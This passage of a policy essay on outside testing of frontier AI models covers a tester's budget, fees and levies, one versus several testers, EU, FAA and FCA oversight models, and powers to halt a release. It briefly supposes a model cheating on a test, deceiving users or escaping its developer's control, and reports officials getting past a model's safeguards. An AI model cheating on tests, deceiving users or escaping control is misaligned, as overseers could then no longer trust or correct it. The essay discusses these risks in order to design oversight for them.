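| Benefits and payroll taxes | 25% of salary | Assumed |
| Managers, offices, security and lawyers | 40% of the cost of technical staff | Assumed |
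| Computing | $400,000 per release | Assumed, with guidance from sourced figures |
| Outside experts and study participants | $500,000 for each deepest round | Assumed |
| Reserve for retests | 20% of everything else | Assumed |

Computing costs are the hardest to estimate. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of test results, puts the model charges for about 230,000 evaluations at $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with a more expensive one. Both figures include an extra 60 per cent for grading by a second model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits. Prices also vary greatly between models. In April 2025, one run of a test for AI assistants cost about $1,265 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 with DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

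The automated rounds take 360 staff-weeks a year, with six people spending two weeks on each of 30 releases. The second round, run 15 times a year, takes 240 staff-weeks, and the deepest round, run six times, takes 360, for a total of 960. Each person spends 20 weeks a year on live tests and the rest of their working time building and improving tests, so the tester needs 48 technical staff.

At $500,000 each, including benefits, those 48 people cost $24 million. Overheads add $9.6 million, computing $12 million and outside experts $3 million, for a subtotal of $48.6 million. The reserve of $9.7 million brings the total to $58.3 million a year. The tester would need to spend some of the reserve on keeping trained people available to run retests.

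### The same bill as a fee, a levy, dues or taxes

A flat user fee would be about $1.9 million per release. If the tester instead charged each developer for the work its model needed, a release needing only the automated round would cost about $1 million, and one that went through all three rounds about $4.8 million. The six releases in the deepest round account for almost half the budget. A flat fee spreads that cost across all 30 releases, which avoids the main problem with hourly billing.

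The most recent estimate of capital spending in a levy proposal comes from Koivula and Tlaie, who put it at $19 billion to $100 billion for each leading company in mid-2025. If all five developers spent $100 billion, a levy of 0.012 per cent would cover the budget. If all five spent $19 billion, the levy would have to be 0.061 per cent, slightly more than the 0.05 per cent Koivula and Tlaie suggested. The biggest companies have probably increased their spending since mid-2025, so the rate needed now could be lower.

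Equal membership dues would be $11.7 million per developer. If one developer left and the workload stayed the same, the other four would owe $14.6 million each. A public appropriation would have to cover the whole $58.3 million, which is almost six times CAISI's allocation and about three-quarters of what AISI probably spends in a year.

| | Base case | Twice as many releases | Tests take twice as long | Both |
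|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 48 | 72 | 72 | 120 |
| Total, or public appropriation | $58.3m | $96.5m | $78.5m | $136.8m |
| Fee per release | $1.9m | $1.6m | $2.6m | $2.3m |
| Levy if each developer spends $100bn | 0.012% | 0.019% | 0.016% | 0.027% |
| Levy if each developer spends $19bn | 0.061% | 0.102% | 0.083% | 0.144% |
| Equal dues for five developers | $11.7m | $19.3m | $15.7m | $27.4m |

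Doubling the number of releases doesn't double the total cost, because the same tests can be used on more models, so the fee per release falls. The table assumes that longer tests need twice the staff time but no extra computing, which may be optimistic for tests in which agents work for days.

A tester funded only by fees would run short of money if releases fell by half. Its income would drop to $29 million, but its costs would drop only to about $39 million because it would still need people to build tests. An annual charge or public money would have to cover the difference.

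A public institute could do the work for less if it could fill the posts. At a salary of $160,000, roughly the middle of CAISI's range, the total falls to $41 million, with overheads unchanged in dollars. Paying METR's salaries costs about $17 million a year more, which is a lot for CAISI but little compared with what the five developers spend on data centres. Finding 48 technical staff, almost twice as many as METR lists, looks harder than finding the money, particularly as the budget leaves little slack for busy periods such as the week in September 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic both released major models.

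UK AISI has considered easing such peaks by doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, though how similar the models must be is unsettled. Automation could help too. If agents halved the time staff spend building tests, the tester would save about $10 million a year, compared with about $4 million from halving staff time in the automated round.

### One large tester or several small ones?

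Dividing 48 people equally among five testers would leave each with nine or ten. Each tester would have to cover five kinds of expertise, so it might have only two biologists, and one resignation could stop half its biological work. Each would also need its own secure systems, and the testers would bid against each other for the same recruits.

The larger cost is duplicated test-building. In the base case, building tests takes the equivalent of 24 people. A second tester that built its own full set of tests would need another 24 and add about $20 million a year, even if the two shared the live work. Five full-service testers for five developers would need 144 technical staff and cost about $139 million. On these figures, that would be a poor use of scarce specialists.

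A second tester may still be worth the $20 million. One organisation can use the same flawed method on every model for years without anyone noticing, and developers could learn to pass its tests. If it closed, or a government stopped it publishing, nobody would be ready to take over. A rival with different assumptions might also look for dangers the first had dismissed.

Competition could also increase the supply of skilled people, since higher salaries give engineers in other fields a reason to retrain. But retraining takes time, and in the first year or two competition would mostly move existing experts between employers. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. A small firm could then qualify in cyber security alone and work for larger testers, without needing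 expertise in biology.

Two or three full testers, supported by such specialists, seem a sensible compromise. They could share software such as AISI's Inspect and publish routine results in a common format so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. But each should design its own tests for questions on which experts disagree, such as whether a model would deceive its users. Two testers that relied on the same three virologists could easily make the same mistake, so whoever assigns the repeat tests should know which subcontractors each tester used and pick a team that used different ones.

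## What government still has to do

Outside testing doesn't need a government with 48 technical staff, but someone has to make a reluctant developer give testers access to its model and pay for the testing, check that the testers are competent, punish people who leak what they learn, and stop a release after a bad result. Governments usually do these things by law. Contracts, insurance and purchasing rules can replace some of that law, but they can replace much more of it for some of these jobs than for others.

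### Access when the developer refuses

Contracts have already given testers a good deal of access. METR read unredacted documents at Anthropic and questioned its staff without any law that required it. A contract can also include a procedure for settling disputes. Kalkar and colleagues want testers to record in advance what information they need, why, and for how long. If Northlight objected to a request, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large platforms. If Northlight still failed to supply something, the tester could report that it had too little evidence for a conclusion, so Northlight couldn't pass by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues would put these rules in law, but most of them would work in a contract.

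Governments could also refuse to buy any model whose developer hasn't signed such a contract, and insurers could refuse to cover it. Like the incentives for joining a voluntary fund, these refusals would have little effect on a developer that gives its models away, and they wouldn't affect one that keeps its best model for its own research.

Contracts also tend to fail when access matters most, because a developer with an alarming model has more reason than usual to let an agreement lapse. AISI had a good working relationship with Anthropic until September 2026, then missed testing Mythos 5.1.

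The best argument against a legal power is that it could damage existing cooperation. A developer that expects to meet an official in court may send lawyers to every meeting and hand over only the minimum. A power that officials could use only after a developer refuses to cooperate would avoid most of that harm, and the European Union has a similar one.

### Europe has the power but few evaluators

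Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if these don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

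According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the office can evaluate a model before release, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But Northlight wouldn't need the office's permission to launch Lumen, so someone at the office would have to decide that Lumen deserved attention and act within Northlight's six weeks.

The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about a third of AISI's staff, and fewer than the 48 technical people needed to test 30 releases a year under the budget above. Britain has more testers than the EU but, unlike the EU, has no power to compel access.

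The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is no public sign yet that it has forced a developer to give it access to a model or ordered a model off the market. Four months is a short time, and the office would gain little by demanding access before it had the staff to use it. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

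Contractors are supposed to fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total and divided among risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. That would cover less than a fifth of one year of the budget above. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, November 2026) reported that the French consultancy Capgemini would lead a group of contractors, and that the programme could result in compulsory technical audits before highly capable models reach the EU market. Capgemini, like Accenture, earns much of its income by helping clients adopt other companies' technology, so the Commission will need to check for the same conflict of interest.

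The Commission is still deciding whom to trust with a power it already has. It has also published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and asked experts about embedded evaluations.

### Who makes the developer pay?

Insurance is the most promising private substitute for a compulsory payment. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require developers that sell to the public sector to carry explicit AI cover. An insurer would then have a reason to demand a test of Lumen before setting a premium, and Northlight would pay for it without a new tax.

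However, an insurer whose policy limits its loss to $500 million has no financial reason to ask whether Lumen might do $50 billion of damage. Developers could also avoid the cost by not selling to governments. Private pressure is therefore a weak replacement for law for the largest risks and for developers that don't want to pay.

The law can avoid creating a fund or a large budget, though, by requiring a company to pay for a review that an official has asked for, as British financial law does. The official then has to make sure that the reviewer is worth the money.

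### How Boeing's own employees came to certify its aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers check that designs meet its rules, because it can't employ specialists in every part of every aircraft. In 2009 Boeing joined a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it picked and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 Boeing staff did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

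The Boeing 737 MAX's new MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not know about the change. According to a House committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA who responded reported undue pressure. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

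Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed, and a larger agency might have believed them too. But an overseer that has delegated nearly everything may not know which work to take back.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing selects and give them advisers inside the agency. The law punishes managers who interfere with the people selected, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating approval of those features. The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new MAX.

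The results have been mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, a fault in manufacturing rather than in the certified design. A month later an expert review ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against delegated staff harder but still possible. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated staff member to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the rules so that Boeing could deliver it on time. By then the FAA could at least identify and punish the pressure. That same month it let Boeing resume some final inspections, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks.

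METR employs the evaluators it places at Anthropic, so they are better protected than Boeing's delegated staff, who worked for Boeing. The closer parallel to Boeing would be an AI agency that let Northlight's own engineers approve Lumen because nobody in government understood the tests.

### Britain's "skilled person" reviews

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also relies on outsiders, but it decides what they examine. If it doubts a bank's checks on money laundering, for example, it can order a review by a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, law firm or accountancy firm. The FCA either approves the bank's choice of reviewer or appoints one itself. The bank must cooperate and pay, and the FCA gets the report. It typically orders a few dozen of these reviews a year.

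One of the best-known reviews concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses. The reviewer, Promontory, found widespread mistreatment, which suggests that a reviewer paid by a bank can still report very damaging findings when a regulator has ordered the work. But the review began in 2014 and the full report became public only in 2018, a period in which Northlight would have released dozens of models. A parliamentary committee published the report against the FCA's wishes.

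An AI regulator could use the same power for narrow questions with short deadlines. If METR and Northlight disagreed about whether Lumen had cheated on a test, the regulator could give a second tester two weeks to settle it. Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea to disputed findings, but they would have their fund's administrator choose the second team and pay it from the fund's reserve. That is safer because the second team may hope for later work from Northlight, as consultancies do from banks.

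The FCA needs enough experts to ask good questions and recognise poor answers, which takes far fewer people than doing every review itself. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the US government should start rebuilding its own expertise immediately.

Private bodies could do much of the routine checking. Insurers and large customers, who have a reason to care about accuracy, might accept reports only from accredited testers. But they may all accept the same cheap certificate, and they can't compel a tester to open its files. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms. The non-profit could revoke a tester's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This looks close to the smallest workable public role, provided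 the officials who approve the standards understand them.

### Do recent Supreme Court rulings rule out an expert agency?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that independent federal agencies are losing the ability to do this sort of work themselves, citing two court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned President Trump's firing of a Federal Trade Commission member whom the law protected from removal without cause. The Federation expects more partisan influence on agencies, which is part of its case for a clearinghouse that oversees private auditors.

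The point about independence is strong. A fixed term and protection from dismissal are the obvious remedies for what happened to CAISI in 2026, but an American court might now strike them down. In 2010, well before *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court removed part of the protection that Congress had given the PCAOB's board. The Court has in the past allowed protection for some lower officials with limited duties, though, so the director of an institute that only measures and reports might keep that protection more easily than the head of a regulator.

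But the clearinghouse would be a government body too, so a president who controlled its leaders could favour friendly firms. Spreading the work among several auditors would still help, because an official would have to influence several firms rather than one office. Assigning auditors by software, as Gujarat does, would give officials less chance to influence who gets chosen.

The point about expertise is weaker because *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws. A judge might now decide, without deferring to the agency, whether a retrained version of Lumen counts as a new model, but courts still defer considerably to agencies on technical facts, such as how well Lumen can hack. Congress can also define its terms more carefully or explicitly give an agency discretion to define them. The rulings are a good reason to write a precise law and require publication of results, but not to give up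 on public testers. They also do not apply in Britain or the EU.

### Keeping secrets without hiding bad news

Contracts come closest to replacing law in protecting secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. Northlight could let testers read its training records only on its own premises, limit what they copy, and sue anyone who breaks the agreement. Kalkar and colleagues also propose security checks on testers and revoking the licences of those who mishandle information.

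Criminal law and counter-intelligence still matter because a lawsuit does little to help once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model. Governments also decide who may see classified information. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the US government for publishing no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive powerful models early, and wants NIST to write some. Without them, a company can't tell why officials have rejected it or whether they have accepted a less secure rival.

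Law may be even more necessary for limiting secrecy. A developer that negotiates its own confidentiality terms will tend to keep embarrassing facts secret along with dangerous ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer and the licensing body, and to a regulator or court if the developer has to fix something. The public would get a standard statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. A developer would have little reason to volunteer all of this, especially the disclosure to a court.

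### Stopping a dangerous release

Private companies have some power to stop a model. Customers can refuse to use it, an insurer can cancel its cover, and a data centre owner could reserve the right in the lease to cut off computing. They could act quickly and without political motives. But a data centre owner that earns billions from Northlight has a strong reason to wait for more evidence. Rivals that jointly refused to deal with Northlight might break competition law. And nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

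The US government already has a blunt power to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't comply without switching the models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said the method it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

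The government lifted the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders still can't judge who was right about the danger. The episode shows that a government can halt a model within hours without an AI law and without explaining its decision.

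A draft federal bill that leaked in October would make such decisions much harder. The 37-page text never names Anthropic, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that Anthropic gave the draft to a few congressional offices. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or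 a model escaping its developer's control.

| Route | Who decides | Grounds | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | National security; no details given | About two and a half weeks in this case |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 |
| Leaked draft bill | A federal court, if Commerce asks | An imminent risk above the draft's thresholds | 45 days at first |
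| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act or a serious, well-supported concern | No set limit |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. States could not suspend a model over catastrophic risks. The evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim does praise the draft's rules on companies' security and on automated AI research.

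Kalkar and colleagues have a different objection. They think thresholds this high steer oversight towards the dangers developers choose to discuss and away from more common harms. The Hugging Face break-in would probably also have fallen below these thresholds.

Cimino replied that a power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that urgent workplace safety cases also go to court. He said the thresholds came from California law and the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Anthropic would rewrite the section overriding state laws and was open to changing the thresholds. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a court can issue an emergency workplace order before hearing from the employer, and that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He would let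 the government suspend the model first and the developer challenge the decision quickly afterwards.

Mowshowitz is right that officials should be able to suspend a model before a court reviews the case. If they wrongly suspended Lumen for ten days, Northlight would lose some sales, but a court that took ten days to stop a dangerous open-weight release would be too late. Anthropic is right that officials can abuse such a power, and June's unexplained order is good evidence. A law could let officials order a suspension of a few days if they gave written reasons citing a tester's finding. The suspension would end automatically unless a court extended it.

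The judge would then have to decide, within days, whether to believe the tester. That would be much harder if the tester had certified itself and Northlight had chosen it.
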